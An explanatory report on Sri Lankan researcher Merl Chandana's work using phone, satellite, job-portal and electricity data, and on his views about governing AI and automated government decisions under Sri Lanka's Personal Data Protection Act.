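# Merl Chandana on AI governance and algorithmic decision-making in South Asia

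## Who is Merl Chandana, and what has the data research found?

Merl Chandana is a researcher who leads the Data, Algorithms and Policy team at LIRNEasia, a research institute in Colombo, Sri Lanka, that works on digital policy and regulation across South and Southeast Asia. He uses large datasets to describe conditions in Sri Lanka and the wider region, and he studies how governments should regulate and use artificial intelligence.

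Chandana has a degree in chemical and process engineering from the University of Moratuwa. Before joining LIRNEasia, he was an analyst in the Analytics Unit of Sri Lanka's Ministry of National Policies and Economic Affairs. His LIRNEasia staff profile, *Merl Chandana*, lists his current title as Senior Research Manager and Team Lead. He has also served on a sub-committee of the presidential committee on a national AI strategy, led a regional team for the Global Index on Responsible AI, and studied the use of AI in Sri Lanka's emergency ambulance service.

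LIRNEasia was founded in 2004, and its data team of data scientists, lawyers and social scientists has worked since 2013, according to LIRNEasia's *Data, Algorithms and Policy*. By 2014 the institute had negotiated access to anonymised historical network records from several Sri Lankan phone companies (LIRNEasia, 2014). *Big Data to Improve Urban Planning* (Samarajiva, Lokanathan and colleagues, 2015) used such records to study land use, crowds and travel patterns in Colombo. Chandana did not co-write that paper, but his studies continue its line of work.

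People in the field call this big data for development, which means using records that phone networks, satellites and websites already produce to answer policy questions in poorer countries. Four other terms recur in Chandana's work. Algorithmic decision-making means using a computer procedure to make, or help make, a decision about a person, such as whether a family qualifies for welfare. Data governance is the laws, institutions and practices that determine who may collect, share and use data, and how. Responsible AI means designing, using and governing AI in ways that respect human rights and ethical principles. Soft law is guidance, standards and principles that are not legally binding.

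### Mapping poverty from phone records and satellites

To send help to poor places, a government needs to know where they are, but Sri Lanka's census comes about once a decade and its household income survey covers too few households to describe small areas. Maps built from these sources still influence where money goes. World Bank (2017) reported that the ministry in charge of Samurdhi, a transfer programme for the poor, used an official poverty map to select 113 of the poorest divisions when it began to reform the programme.

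Chandana and his colleague Chanuka Algama studied whether phone records and satellite data could be used to estimate poverty in the years between censuses. *Using mobile call detail records (CDRs) and remote sensing data* (Algama and Chandana, 2023) is a draft in which they tried to repeat in Sri Lanka what Steele, Sundsøy and colleagues had done in Bangladesh in *Mapping poverty using mobile phone and satellite data* (2017). The later version, *Informing Public Policy with Machine Learning* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2025), keeps Chandana as second author and adds Viren Dias, who had developed the census-based poverty maps, and Kasun Amarasinghe. Algama presented it as a poster at a workshop of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on AI (LIRNEasia, 2025).

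The study covers all of Sri Lanka at the level of the Grama Niladhari (GN) division, the country's smallest administrative unit, except for 37 GN divisions where nobody lives. Several GN divisions make up a divisional secretariat (DS) division.

Algama and Chandana first needed a "ground truth", a measure of poverty against which to train and check the models. Sri Lanka publishes none at GN level, so they built one from the 2012 census. They started with 109 variables describing households and their members, cut these to 61, and standardised them. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these variables that varies most across divisions, and took that sum as each division's score. They assume that this score reflects socio-economic status, and call it only a moderately accurate approximation of poverty.

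The phone data were call detail records for 2013 from two of the country's leading operators. These records show when and where calls took place and between which numbers, but not what was said. The team used them to work out how many calls people made and received, how long the calls lasted, how many came at night, how far users travelled, how often they called each contact, and whether they had a smartphone or a basic handset. The records locate a call only by its tower, so the researchers mapped the area closest to each tower and then transferred the values from those areas to GN boundaries. The location data are most precise in cities, where towers are closer together than in the countryside.

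The team assembled 25 map datasets, including night-time lights, vegetation, rainfall, elevation and distance to roads. The 2025 version adds raw images from the Landsat 8 satellite. A convolutional neural network, a type of model that learns visual patterns, condensed each division's image into 128 numbers, which improved the results only slightly.

The 2023 draft tested two ways of turning the inputs into a poverty score. One was unsupervised, meaning that it did not use the census index. It took the first principal component of the phone and satellite features as the score. Satellite and map data alone identified 45 percent of the poorest quarter of GN divisions. Phone data alone identified 6.1 percent, and the two together identified 3.3 percent.

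Algama and Chandana describe this only as very poor performance, but it is much worse than chance, since a random quarter of the divisions would contain about 25 percent of the poorest quarter. The phone score may have run backwards, because a principal component has no built-in direction and the analyst has to decide which end is the poor one. For the poorest half of divisions, the score was right 30 percent of the time. Flipping it would have made it right 70 percent of the time, close to the 71 percent from satellites.

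The other approach was supervised, meaning that the models learned from the census index itself. The best model in the draft was a spatial lag model, y = ρWy + Xβ + ε, where y is the index, X the phone and satellite features, β their weights, Wy the average index of neighbouring divisions, ρ the strength of the neighbours' influence, and ε the error. It explained about 82 percent of the variation in the index with both kinds of data, 81 percent with satellite data alone, and 78 percent with phone data alone. Some of that fit probably comes from the neighbours' scores, since a model with only phone data and no Wy term explained just 46 percent. Those scores would not be available in a year without a census.

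#### Judging a map by the decision it serves

The 2025 paper added machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees, such as random forest and XGBoost. It also changed the test. Most poverty-mapping studies report R², the share of variation that a model explains. Algama and colleagues argue that this treats every error as equally important, while an official with money for 200 villages needs only the right 200. They therefore ranked divisions from poorest to least poor and counted how many of the truly poorest appeared at the top. Their national results show how far the two yardsticks can part:

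| Data and model | R² | Poorest 25 DS divisions found | Poorest 100 GN divisions found | Poorest 500 GN divisions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and satellite, XGBoost | 0.81 | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Phone and satellite, random forest | 0.80 | 84% | 68% | 75% |
| Phone and satellite, spatial lag | 0.80 | 76% | 33% | 64% |
| Satellite only, XGBoost | 0.82 | 76% | 73% | 68% |
| Phone only, XGBoost | 0.70 | 77% | 56% | 71% |

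The random forest and the spatial lag model perform equally well by R², but an official looking for the 100 poorest GN divisions would find twice as many of them with the random forest. The paper's most useful idea is that models with similar R² can differ this much in finding the poorest places, and that idea does not depend on phone data or on Sri Lanka. The team also compared its models with a simpler method, ranking places by how dark they are at night. In a hypothetical programme for 200 GN divisions, the models found more than twice as many of the poorest as the best simple ranking did.

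LIRNEasia publicises the finding that phone and satellite data together identified 22 of the 25 poorest DS divisions, the 88 percent in the first row. Satellite data alone identified 19, so adding phone records found three more. Adding them found no more of the 100 poorest GN divisions. Phone records helped more in towns, where a random forest using phone data alone found 83 percent of the 100 poorest urban divisions, compared with 61 percent using satellite data. The authors suggest that others start with satellite data because phone records also require privacy safeguards, legal advice and the operators' consent.

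Neighbouring places resemble each other, so testing a model on a division next to its training data can overstate its accuracy. To prevent this, the researchers trained on 60 percent of DS divisions and tested on another 20 percent, repeating this 1,000 times with different splits. In a further test they held out one of the nine provinces at a time. But the paper also states that the team "intentionally overfitted" models to the census measures because they lacked independent data, and it does not make clear which of the published percentages come from held-out places. The official poverty estimates used as a benchmark draw on the same 2012 census as the index. The 22 out of 25 is therefore good evidence that phone and satellite data can reproduce the poverty map of 2012–13. Whether such data could have tracked a later shock is untested, and the researchers say that their method assumes a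 stable link between poverty and the data.

The phone records leave out people without phones and customers of other operators, and several people who share a handset look like a single user. Neither version of the study discusses people without phones, though the authors list other limits of the phone data: it covers a single period, has fewer features than the Bangladesh study had, and faces legal and privacy hurdles. At the AAAI workshop, visitors to the poster asked how the method would carry over to regions with less mobile data. The satellite layer reduces the problem because it covers every division, whether or not people there make calls. But the map scores places, not households, so it cannot find a poor family in a comfortable division. The inputs also include a map of ethnic groups, and the papers do not examine whether using it could bias a ranking for or against a community.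 In a country where ethnicity has been so politically charged, an agency would want that checked before using the map to decide where to spend money.

### Where the cities are

LIRNEasia's *Towards a Better Understanding of Sri Lankan Cities Using Satellite Imagery* (2022) is a post by Chandana about a pilot study that used satellite images. Homagama is about 10 kilometres from Maharagama, one of Sri Lanka's most densely populated cities, and large parts of Homagama are packed with buildings. It is officially rural because Sri Lanka counts a place as urban only if a municipal or urban council runs it, and Homagama has a Pradeshiya Sabha, the type of local council that the law treats as rural. When the country abolished its town councils in 1987, its official urban population fell immediately.

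Under the official definition, about 18 percent of Sri Lankans live in urban areas. Two other definitions, which use features such as population density and travel time, put the share at 43.8 and 47 percent. The classification affects how much money a place gets for services and infrastructure, and how the state responds to an epidemic or a flood there.

Chandana's team mapped buildings instead of relying on the administrative label. They used detailed Google imagery to mark sample points as built-up or not, then trained a random forest on European Sentinel satellite images from 2020, in which each pixel covers 10 metres. In Colombo district, the model was right nearly 90 percent of the time. The tools and images were free, so the team could repeat the mapping cheaply each year. The accuracy figure covers only Colombo, the district the researchers knew best by eye, and does not show whether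 the errors cluster at the urban fringe, where places like Homagama are. A map of buildings also does not establish how many buildings an area needs to count as a town.

### What job websites leave out

The research on online job portals gives the fullest treatment of who is missing. Chandana wrote the Asian Development Bank's *Leveraging Online Job Portal Data in Asia and the Pacific* (2024) with Ayesha Zainudeen and Imaad Muwahid of LIRNEasia and Madhavi Pundit of the bank. It grew out of a literature review in *Use of online job portal data in research and in practice* (Chandana and Jayawickrama, 2022). Labour surveys are slow and costly, while job sites show almost at once which skills employers want. The 2024 study was meant to find out whether economists could use that information.

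In 2022 they examined 34 job portals in 12 economies, including Bangladesh, Bhutan, Singapore and Fiji. They looked at five to ten advertisements on each portal, studied the jobseeker profile forms on ten of the portals, and interviewed seven portal operators and researchers. The study examined what the sites record, so it does not estimate wages or vacancies.

They found patchy data. All 34 portals carried advertisements as text, but seven also posted images, which a computer must convert before anyone can count them. On one Sri Lankan site, employers almost always chose images. Thirty portals had a separate field for the job's location, but only seven had one for required skills, which a study of skills needs most. Salary fields were common, but on a third of the portals that had them, they were blank or read "negotiable". Six portals had largely standardised their advertisements, and 14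 left most of the content to free text.

Even tidy data from the portals would describe only part of the labour market. Most of the vacancies are white-collar, only seven portals listed government jobs, and informal work is often not advertised online. According to the report, women are also likely to be underrepresented in the data on jobseekers, because they have less time and, on average, weaker digital skills, and so will leave more profile fields empty than men. The report says researchers can use portals to watch trends, but need a proper survey of new vacancies to correct the bias before drawing conclusions about the whole labour market.

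### Electricity use in 4,063 homes

*Residential Electricity Consumption Dataset for Sri Lanka (RECON-SL)* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that joins the researchers' own survey to records a utility already held. The paper has nine authors and lists Chandana as the main author and as supervisor of all the work on the dataset.

The team randomly sampled customers of Lanka Electricity Company, which supplies about 500,000 households along the western coast. Interviewers visited 4,063 homes and asked about rooms, appliances, occupants and habits. They returned twice, and 84 percent of the homes were still in the study at the third round. With the residents' consent, the researchers linked the answers to monthly bills and, for 1,438 homes, to smart-meter readings taken as often as every 15 minutes. A comparable dataset from Pakistan covers 42 properties.

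The billing data are nearly complete, but equipment and server failures left the team with only about 20 percent of the 15-minute smart-meter readings it had asked for, and 48 percent of a coarser six-hour series. The utility lost all the readings from 350 surveyed homes. It also raised concerns that halted the fieldwork from the end of January to July 2024, so the three rounds were closer together than planned. Relying on a data holder had also been a drawback in the phone study, but here it directly affected the data.

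The authors warn against using the dataset to describe Sri Lanka as a whole, since it covers one company's mostly urban territory. The smart-meter homes are even more concentrated, with nearly two thirds of those in the first survey round belonging to a single branch, Moratuwa. The files don't include exact household income, which limits what researchers can learn about who struggles to pay.

The result so far is the dataset. People had downloaded it more than 200 times when the paper appeared, and the authors knew of no peer-reviewed study that used it. They are working on a way to spot homes that use electricity inefficiently. They advise others to build on a few easily collected facts, because no utility is likely to repeat such a long survey at scale. Before release they removed names and addresses and gave locations only by DS division, but they caution that someone might still identify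 a household by combining the files with other data.

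## How should Sri Lanka govern AI, in Chandana's view?

Chandana thinks Sri Lanka should govern AI with the laws it already has, issue non-binding guidance where those laws are unclear, and hold off on a comprehensive AI act. He gave his fullest account of this view in an interview with the Colombo newspaper *The Morning* (Munasinghe 2025, *Implementation is the crucial next step for AI governance*). He presents it as the approach of the national AI strategy, which the government published in draft in July 2024.

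### From a discussion paper to a draft strategy

Before the government had an AI policy, LIRNEasia's discussion paper *Towards a Realistic AI Policy for Sri Lanka* considered what the country would need to think about if it drafted one. LIRNEasia lists the paper under Ramathi Bandaranayake's name, along with a report on how Singapore and India had put AI ethics principles into practice. The paper gives background to Chandana's views but does not state them, though he later drew on the same two countries.

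The official process began when President Ranil Wickremesinghe, according to the President's Office, told the Ministry of Technology to form a task force of AI experts and write a concept paper on promoting the technology. In 2023 he appointed the Committee on Formulating a Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, whose volunteer members came from government, business, universities and civil society. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) supported the work, and its *Stepping into the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes an assessment of the country's readiness for AI, which included a workshop for more than 80 officials.

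In March 2024 the committee produced a white paper on the state of AI in Sri Lanka, with a first outline of a strategy. The full draft, the Government of Sri Lanka's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024), followed four months later.

Both documents list Chandana on the AI Foundations Sub-Committee, which had 24 members at the time of the draft. He did not sit on the main committee, which Romesh Ranawana chaired. Another sub-committee member, Sriganesh Lokanathan, was responsible for writing the draft as a UNDP consultant. Lokanathan had co-founded LIRNEasia's big data practice and co-wrote its 2015 paper on Colombo. People with ties to LIRNEasia were therefore involved in producing the draft, but it does not attribute passages to individuals, and Chandana's membership does not show that he wrote any of them.

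### What the draft would do

Because Sri Lanka makes little use of AI and has little experience governing it, the draft's chapter on safe and trustworthy AI proposes starting with "a minimal set of necessary safeguards" and adding to them as officials learn.

An expert advisory council would help the government write a framework of principles and guidelines for responsible AI. The government would then look for gaps in existing laws, including the Personal Data Protection Act, and write a second framework on regulation. High-risk uses of AI would get more oversight than low-risk ones. Under a phased plan, the government would then update current laws where it could, write new ones "as required", and enforce the rules with regular audits of AI systems. The draft also includes commitments to train judges, write guidelines for particular sectors, and try out a regulatory sandbox, a controlled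 setting in which companies can test new products while a regulator watches.

Chandana told Munasinghe that the strategy had favoured a phased, soft-law approach from the beginning. The draft is phased, but only part of it is soft law. It also proposes mandatory disclosure and explanation for AI systems in critical domains, with a human involved in the decision where necessary. These binding duties go further than anything Chandana asks for in the interview.

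The draft would also create a National Centre for AI, a Treasury-funded private corporation under a new Digital Transformation Agency. The centre would be responsible for the strategy, oversee its execution and revise its targets every year. It would promote AI in government and business and write policies and guidelines for responsible use.

The Data Protection Authority, the regulator under the data protection act, already oversees some automated decisions. The draft would require it to align its rules on these decisions with the national AI framework, through a consultation run by the country's lead AI organisation. That organisation, whose job is to spread AI, would then have some influence over the regulator that protects people from its misuse. The draft presents this as coordination and does not discuss the conflict it could create.

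### Why Chandana would start with existing laws

Chandana argues that Sri Lanka needs to start governing AI now. AI may be less visible there than in countries with large AI companies, he says, but hospitals, shops, banks, transport firms and online sellers are already adopting it. The government is also building new digital services that will produce large amounts of data, and public agencies and private firms feel pressure to use AI quickly.

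Chandana gives two reasons against governing AI through a single large law. AI changes faster than a legislature can update detailed rules, and Sri Lanka lacks the regulatory capacity to implement them. He cites the European Union's AI Act, a comprehensive law that sets duties according to risk, as a warning. European lawmakers had to revise their plans substantially after the rise of generative AI, and they still have difficulty implementing the law.

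In his view Sri Lanka already has much of what it needs. The main laws he would use are these:

| Law | What Chandana would use it for | What he would add |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Equal treatment of citizens | Training for judges and lawyers |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Inaccurate or outdated data, unjustified profiling, decisions that a computer makes alone | Clearer or wider protections for AI |
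| Right to Information Act | Disclosure when the government uses AI in public services | A broad reading or an amendment |
| Consumer Affairs Authority Act | Faulty AI products and discriminatory prices | A reading of "unfair trade practices" that covers algorithms |
| Computer Crime Act | Cybercrime | The pending Cybersecurity Bill |

The consumer law shows how this would work. Parliament wrote it for ordinary goods and services, and it does not mention algorithmic pricing. Suppose an online seller charges some customers more because an algorithm has inferred that they are vulnerable, and gives them no explanation or way to object. Chandana thinks the Consumer Affairs Authority could treat this as an unfair trade practice under its present powers.

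Soft law would fill in the detail. If people worried about bias in medical AI, for example, the country's AI authority could work with health experts on guidelines for data, model design and oversight. This would be quicker than legislation, and officials could change the guidelines as they learned. But enforcement in Chandana's proposal would come mostly from the existing statutes, which are hard law. A hospital or lender that ignored the guidelines could be held to account under the data protection act.

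Chandana thinks proportionate regulation can help companies, because customers are more willing to use a product when they know safeguards exist. But he thinks rules that are confusing, or that require expensive audits of low-risk products, hold companies back, especially small ones.

LIRNEasia reported that at the AI Asia Summit in Colombo in 2024, Chandana had already called for the public sector to adopt AI strategically and in phases. He noted that Sri Lanka's pilot projects often began with good data and with decision-makers who knew their field well.

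His colleague Ashwini Natesan, a LIRNEasia fellow who sat on the same sub-committee, argued in a May 2026 newspaper article that Sri Lanka must settle how it collects, shares and protects data before it turns to advanced AI applications. Chandana also relies heavily on data protection, but in the interview he does not say that other work on AI must wait for it.

### What he takes from abroad

Chandana says a country cannot copy another's regulatory model whole, because so much depends on what its state can do. He finds India the more relevant comparison, since it also has to balance innovation and governance with limited resources. India considered a dedicated AI law and then moved towards guidelines, supported by a data protection law and an AI Safety Institute that coordinates work in the field. Indian industry bodies also write their own ethical principles.

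He takes more practical tools from Singapore. Its data protection agency wrote a model framework for AI governance and a guide to help companies apply it. The state also supports AI Verify, open-source software that companies can use to test their systems against international standards. Singapore uses regulatory sandboxes too, which let officials learn about a technology's risks while companies experiment without immediate fear of breaking the law. Sri Lanka's draft strategy proposes to adapt AI Verify and run its own sandbox.

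Both examples show that a country can go without an EU-style act, but they are weaker evidence that a country with little capacity can do so successfully. Chandana points out that India has strong technical and policy talent at the centre of government, and that Singapore's data protection agency has significant expertise. Supervising a sandbox and interpreting a testing tool's results both require such expertise. Chandana proposes that Sri Lanka begin with the parts it can manage, but he does not say which parts those are.

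### Who would do the overseeing

Chandana would rather use existing institutions than create bodies that need time, money and scarce experts. He describes two ways to do this.

One option is for regulators that already deal with data, digital systems and compliance to oversee AI as well, as several other countries have done. The Data Protection Authority is an obvious candidate, although Chandana does not name it here. He warns that the extra work could overload institutions that are still establishing their main functions.

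The other is an AI governance council with members from different sectors. It would set ethical direction, issue guidance and coordinate government and industry. It would not need its own law and could sit inside a ministry or GovTech, a state body that leads on digital matters. The council could start sooner than a regulator with new powers, but it could not fine anyone or order an agency to switch off a faulty system. Placing it in an organisation that promotes digital services would also raise the same conflict of interest as the draft's national centre.

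LIRNEasia's account of the interview, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026), makes the proposal sound firmer than the interview does, listing "enforceable oversight mechanisms" among the things Chandana stressed. In the interview, he uses "enforceable" for the rights and duties in the data protection act, and the council he describes would have no legal powers.

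His preference for existing bodies is also in some tension with the draft strategy, which proposes an advisory council, a strategy board, an expert panel and a steering committee of ministries, in addition to the national centre and its parent agency. Chandana did not discuss the centre in the interview, but he did say that an official strategy would allow the state to form "implementation bodies", so he does not oppose every new organisation. A new centre could also carry out projects while existing regulators supervise them. The draft does not separate these two jobs cleanly, because its centre would also write guidelines and have a trust and safety arm.

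Supporters of a national AI centre have a reasonable case. Mahendra Samarawickrama, a member of the main strategy committee, argues in the Daily Mirror's *Copy not global AI models but develop own* that Sri Lankan universities and companies develop AI in isolation from one another. He thinks a national centre could bring their work together and coordinate policy, which an overstretched regulator would struggle to do. Chandana also sees the need for coordination, but he asks for a committee and worries more about who would sit on it. A committee of volunteers produced the draft strategy, and Chandana says too many committees rely on volunteers with several other jobs, which hinders progress.

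### Elections and catastrophic risk

Before the 2024 presidential election, Chandana spoke to the *Sunday Times* of Sri Lanka about how AI might mislead voters. LIRNEasia reported that he pointed to AI's ability to generate text, video, audio and photos, and urged action on misleading and harmful content. The institute also tested Dissect, an AI fact-checking tool that works with Sinhala websites.

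In the comments LIRNEasia reports, Chandana warns about what the technology can do but does not propose a particular rule. The draft strategy says that any attempt to regulate such content must also protect freedom of expression. Chandana did not return to elections in the 2025 interview, and none of the laws he listed there deals specifically with election falsehoods. His proposal is therefore less developed on elections than on pricing or personal data.

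The interview does not cover catastrophic risk either, meaning the possibility that very capable AI systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. After saying that AI's risks are not distant, Chandana discusses biased data, unfair prices, automated scoring and careless adoption. This means that he designed his proposal for harms that existing laws already recognise in some form, not necessarily that he dismisses larger dangers.

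### Does weak capacity favour soft law?

A state that would struggle to enforce a new AI law may also struggle to enforce its existing laws when AI is involved, which is a difficulty for Chandana's argument from capacity. The Consumer Affairs Authority could quickly reinterpret "unfair trade practices", but it would then have to show that an app charges similar customers different prices and find out why. A judge would have to decide when a statistical model treats people unequally. The constitutional route is also narrow, since Sri Lanka's Supreme Court hears fundamental-rights complaints about executive or administrative action, which leaves out most private companies.

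Sri Lanka's data protection system is still young. *Digitalisation or dependency?*, an opinion piece in the Daily FT, argues that the system's institutions need more capacity and independence before the state expands large biometric or AI systems. It also calls for legal safeguards and labour protections to come before spending on technology.

Chandana accepts part of this objection. He says that judges, lawyers, regulators and frontline officials will need training under any approach. If so, a shortage of skills is not by itself a reason to choose either old laws or a new one. The better arguments for his approach are that it can start at once and that early cases would show Parliament where the real gaps in the law are.

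For that to work, people must know when a computer was used in a decision about them. Otherwise they will not complain, and regulators will have no cases to learn from. Chandana favours public registers of government AI and published summaries of audits, but if these are voluntary, the agencies with most to hide can stay out. An amendment to the Right to Information Act, which he also mentions, would bind public bodies, and the draft strategy's mandatory disclosure could reach private firms in critical domains. A phased approach probably needs at least one such binding rule early on. It also needs a test for when guidance has failed and a law should replace it, which Chandana does not offer.

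#### The pressure for binding law

Some of the pressure for legislation comes from the people who run the policy process. The Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka to unveil AI legislative roadmap in coming months* reports that Ranawana, speaking as chair of an AI Advisory Committee, promised a white paper on AI legislation within two to three months. The roadmap was to follow models such as Singapore and Estonia. Chandana cites Singapore as an example of a lighter approach, so the plan might not have meant an EU-style act.

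The government has since moved towards a wider law. The Daily FT's *Cabinet directs Legal Draftsman to prepare Digital Economy Bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a bill to set up a new institutional framework for the digital economy, including support for AI. Cabinet spokesman Nalinda Jayatissa called legal powers essential for putting the national digital policy and guidelines into effect, which is a direct argument against relying on guidance alone. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026) adds that the framework should cover regulation and enforcement as well as policymaking.

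Chandana could answer with evidence from other countries. Chowdhury and Das (2026) argue in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* that Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia are rushing to regulate AI without the institutions to make the rules work. Bangladesh's new AI policy alone proposes seven regulatory bodies. This is a strong objection to copying the EU's act in Colombo, but a weaker one to the Digital Economy Bill, which is intended to create an institution with powers. The bill would still need staff to succeed, and the government says the new framework must attract skilled people. Chandana's concern about capacity therefore applies to the bill too, even if his preference for existing bodies does not prevail.

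### Where the strategy stands in late 2026

Accounts of the strategy's status conflict. The Daily FT column *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka* (November 2026) states that the Cabinet approved it in August 2024, and press reports a year after that approval date described it as released. But in June 2025 Hans Wijayasuriya, the president's chief adviser on the digital economy, told the website Biometric Update that a national AI policy was still in draft (*Sri Lanka emphasizes AI for digital economy growth*). In December 2025 Chandana also called the strategy a draft and said that the government had yet to release an updated version.

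A change of government may explain some of this. Wickremesinghe was president when the draft appeared, and Anura Kumara Dissanayake took office after the election that September. Approval by the old Cabinet would not have committed the new one. Approval in August would also have come only a month after the draft, whose foreword called for several months of public consultation before adoption. Chandana's account fits these facts better than the claim that Sri Lanka has had a settled strategy since 2024. The reports on the Digital Economy Bill refer to a national digital policy but do not mention an updated AI strategy. The November column still dates the strategy to 2024 and criticizes the slow progress.

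Chandana had expected the updated strategy to become official policy "in the near future", and he made its release the first of three priorities. An official document would let the government move budgets and assign responsibilities, which is hard to do with only a draft. His second priority was a coordination committee whose members have enough time, the right skills and a clear mandate. The third was a short set of principles for AI ethics and governance, which should be the easiest because the 2024 draft already contains seven core principles that the government could shorten and adopt.

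Plans for new organisations have moved faster than the strategy. In July 2026 the telecoms company SLT-Mobitel announced that it would be a founding member of a National AI Institute. The Daily FT's *SLT-Mobitel champions National AI Institute to power Sri Lanka's AI future* (2026) describes the institute as still in development, with plans to support research and host national discussions on AI governance. In October, Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka and Singapore Join Forces to Launch Artificial Intelligence Centre* (2026) reported plans for a separate AI centre with Singapore. The bill's new framework would be a third institution with some role in AI, so the coordination committee that Chandana wanted would have more to coordinate.

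## What protects people when governments use algorithms to decide?

A Sri Lankan who loses a benefit through an automated decision cannot yet use the data protection act to have that decision reviewed. Parliament created a right to such a review in 2022 and revised it in 2025, but as of December 2026 the government has not brought it into force. Chandana would build on that right and add public registers of government AI, explanations of individual decisions, routes of appeal and published audit summaries. His views come mainly from a conference panel and a newspaper interview, not from a study of a system in use.

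### Starting with small projects

At the AI Asia Summit in Colombo in 2024, Chandana spoke about how the public sector should adopt AI. According to LIRNEasia's *Adopting AI in Sri Lanka’s public sector with vision & caution* (2024), he said that government agencies work under particular constraints because they have little money and limited capacity, spend public funds, and must treat every citizen fairly. He advised them to avoid large AI projects they might struggle to maintain, and to begin with something manageable, learn from it, and document each phase so that later policies can use the lessons.

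The Sri Lankan pilots he drew on often had good data and expert decision-makers. Most offices will have worse records and fewer experts, so a successful pilot is weak evidence that a national roll-out would work.

A project that is small for a ministry can also be very serious for the people in it. A trial in a single district could cut off a family's only income. Good documentation would help the next team of officials, but the family would need a way to find out what had happened and get the decision changed.

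Chandana's research on emergency ambulances might show how he applies his own advice, but his LIRNEasia profile describes only the project's aims, which include AI tools that are equitable, safe, transparent and accountable, and not its design or results. If software sends the only available ambulance to the wrong caller, a review several weeks later comes too late, so an ambulance service would have to rely much more on testing the software beforehand and on dispatchers who can overrule it than on appeals.

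### Registers, explanations and audits

In the 2025 interview, Chandana told Munasinghe that the common view of AI systems as "black boxes" is partly overstated. He thinks people can hold a government to account without understanding every technical detail, as long as they know when and why it uses AI and how that affects them. He distinguishes transparency about a whole system from transparency about a single decision.

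For whole systems, Chandana proposes an AI use register, a public list of the AI systems a government uses, with their purposes, the types of data involved and the groups they may affect. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a set of case studies from Chile, the European Union and the UK, describes such registers as "windows" meant to let people see how a system works and where its data come from. Chandana cites the UK as a country that already has a register, but gives no evidence that it is complete or that people use it.

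A register of AI could also miss some of the programs that matter most. Software that compares two lists of names may be too simple for an agency to call AI, yet it can determine who gets paid. A Sri Lankan register would be more useful if it covered any computer procedure used in decisions about individuals.

Chandana wants people to know what data an agency used in their case, which factors mattered, and how to question or appeal the result. He would not require agencies to publish source code. Rejected applicants could rarely use the code, but if an agency told them which fact led to the rejection, they could check it.

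He also supports independent audits, with published summaries on fairness, accuracy and possible harm. The audits would show problems that no single complaint reveals. If a system checks one million households and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it makes 10,000 mistakes. A summary that reports only "99 percent accuracy" would leave out the number of families affected. Chandana does not say who should choose the auditors or whether a regulator should see the full report.

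The Right to Information Act could support all of this. Under the broad reading Chandana favours, a journalist or charity could use it to request records that an agency had left out of its register.

### What section 18 offers

Section 18 of Sri Lanka's *Personal Data Protection Act, No. 9 of 2022* is the closest thing in the country's law to a right against algorithmic decisions. A person may ask a "controller", the public body or company that determines why and how it processes personal data, to review a decision based "solely on automated processing". The decision must have had, or be likely to have, "an irreversible and continuous impact" on the person's rights and freedoms. The Act defines automated processing as processing that involves no manual processing.

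Chandana described the right as covering automated decisions with "significant effects", a much lower threshold than the act's. Wrongly refusing someone a one-off grant has a significant effect, but a controller could argue that the impact is not continuous. An agency that wrongly stops a monthly payment could argue that paying the arrears would reverse the harm.

#### The exceptions

Parliament also excluded four kinds of automated decision from the right to review:

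- decisions that a written law binding the controller authorises;
- decisions authorised in a manner that the Data Protection Authority determines;
- decisions based on the person's consent;
- decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, unless they involve special categories of data such as health, biometrics or ethnic origin.

These exceptions could remove much of the protection that Chandana describes. He names credit, welfare, recruitment and risk assessment as areas where the act creates legal accountability for the use of AI. But a bank could argue that it needs an automated credit check before it signs a loan contract, and an employer could say the same about screening applicants. A welfare agency could point to the law that gives it power to decide who qualifies. The act is unclear on whether that law must authorise the automation itself or only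 the agency's power to decide. If the power to decide is enough, most decisions by public bodies would fall outside section 18.

The contract exception also makes consumer law more important for algorithmic pricing. Section 18 would probably not help an online shopper overcharged by an algorithm, since the price is part of the contract and the seller can refund the difference. Consumer law, as Chandana reads it, would cover that shopper, but it would do little for someone in a dispute with a welfare office.

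Controllers that rely on an exception must still follow any safeguards the Authority sets by rules. The Authority could require a welfare agency to warn people before it stops a payment, or to have an official check the evidence. It can also make rules on profiling and automated decisions more generally. Such rules would be binding, unlike guidance, and would restore some of the lost protection without a new act.

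#### What Parliament changed in 2025

The Sri Lankan Parliament's *Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act, No. 22 of 2025* made only one change to section 18 itself. The section keeps the word "solely", but it now covers impacts on rights under the Constitution as well as under other written law. The Data Protection Authority's circular to public bodies, *Application of PDPA in the Public Sector* (2026), gives equality and non-discrimination as examples. This fits Chandana's view that the Constitution should be one of the main protections against biased AI.

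It also changed the procedure for reviews under section 18. A controller must now answer a request for review within one month, or within three if it gives reasons for needing longer. It must normally handle the request free of charge, give reasons for any refusal unless a written law forbids it, and tell the person about the right to appeal to the Authority.

The same amendment gave controllers more grounds to refuse requests under section 18. These grounds, which had applied only to other requests, include national security, technical feasibility, and any inquiry or procedure under a written law. An agency looking for welfare fraud might use the last ground to refuse requests from people it had flagged.

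Even someone who meets every condition can demand only a review. The act does not require a human to conduct it or the agency to suspend the decision in the meantime. If the agency refuses, the Authority can rule on whether the refusal was lawful, and either side can then go to the Court of Appeal within 30 days. Parliament provided no equivalent appeal for a person whose agency reviews the decision and repeats its mistake. An agency that wants to avoid the Authority might therefore do better to grant a hasty review than to refuse one.

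#### When the right will start

President Dissanayake, who is also the minister of digital economy, has set 1 January 2027 as the start date for some parts of the act. The Gazette of Sri Lanka's *Order under subsection (3) of Section 1* (2026) lists sections 2 and 3, Part I on data processing, and Part III on controllers and processors. It does not list Part II, which contains section 18. According to the law firm Neelakandan's *Data Protection in Transition* (2026), the penalties in Part VII will not apply from that date either. They include fines of up to 10 million rupees each time an organisation fails to comply with a directive.

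The part of the act covering the regulator, the Data Protection Authority, took effect in July 2023, and the authority's chairman and board took office the following month. But in August 2026 the authority told public bodies that it would investigate complaints and hear appeals only once the relevant provisions were in operation.

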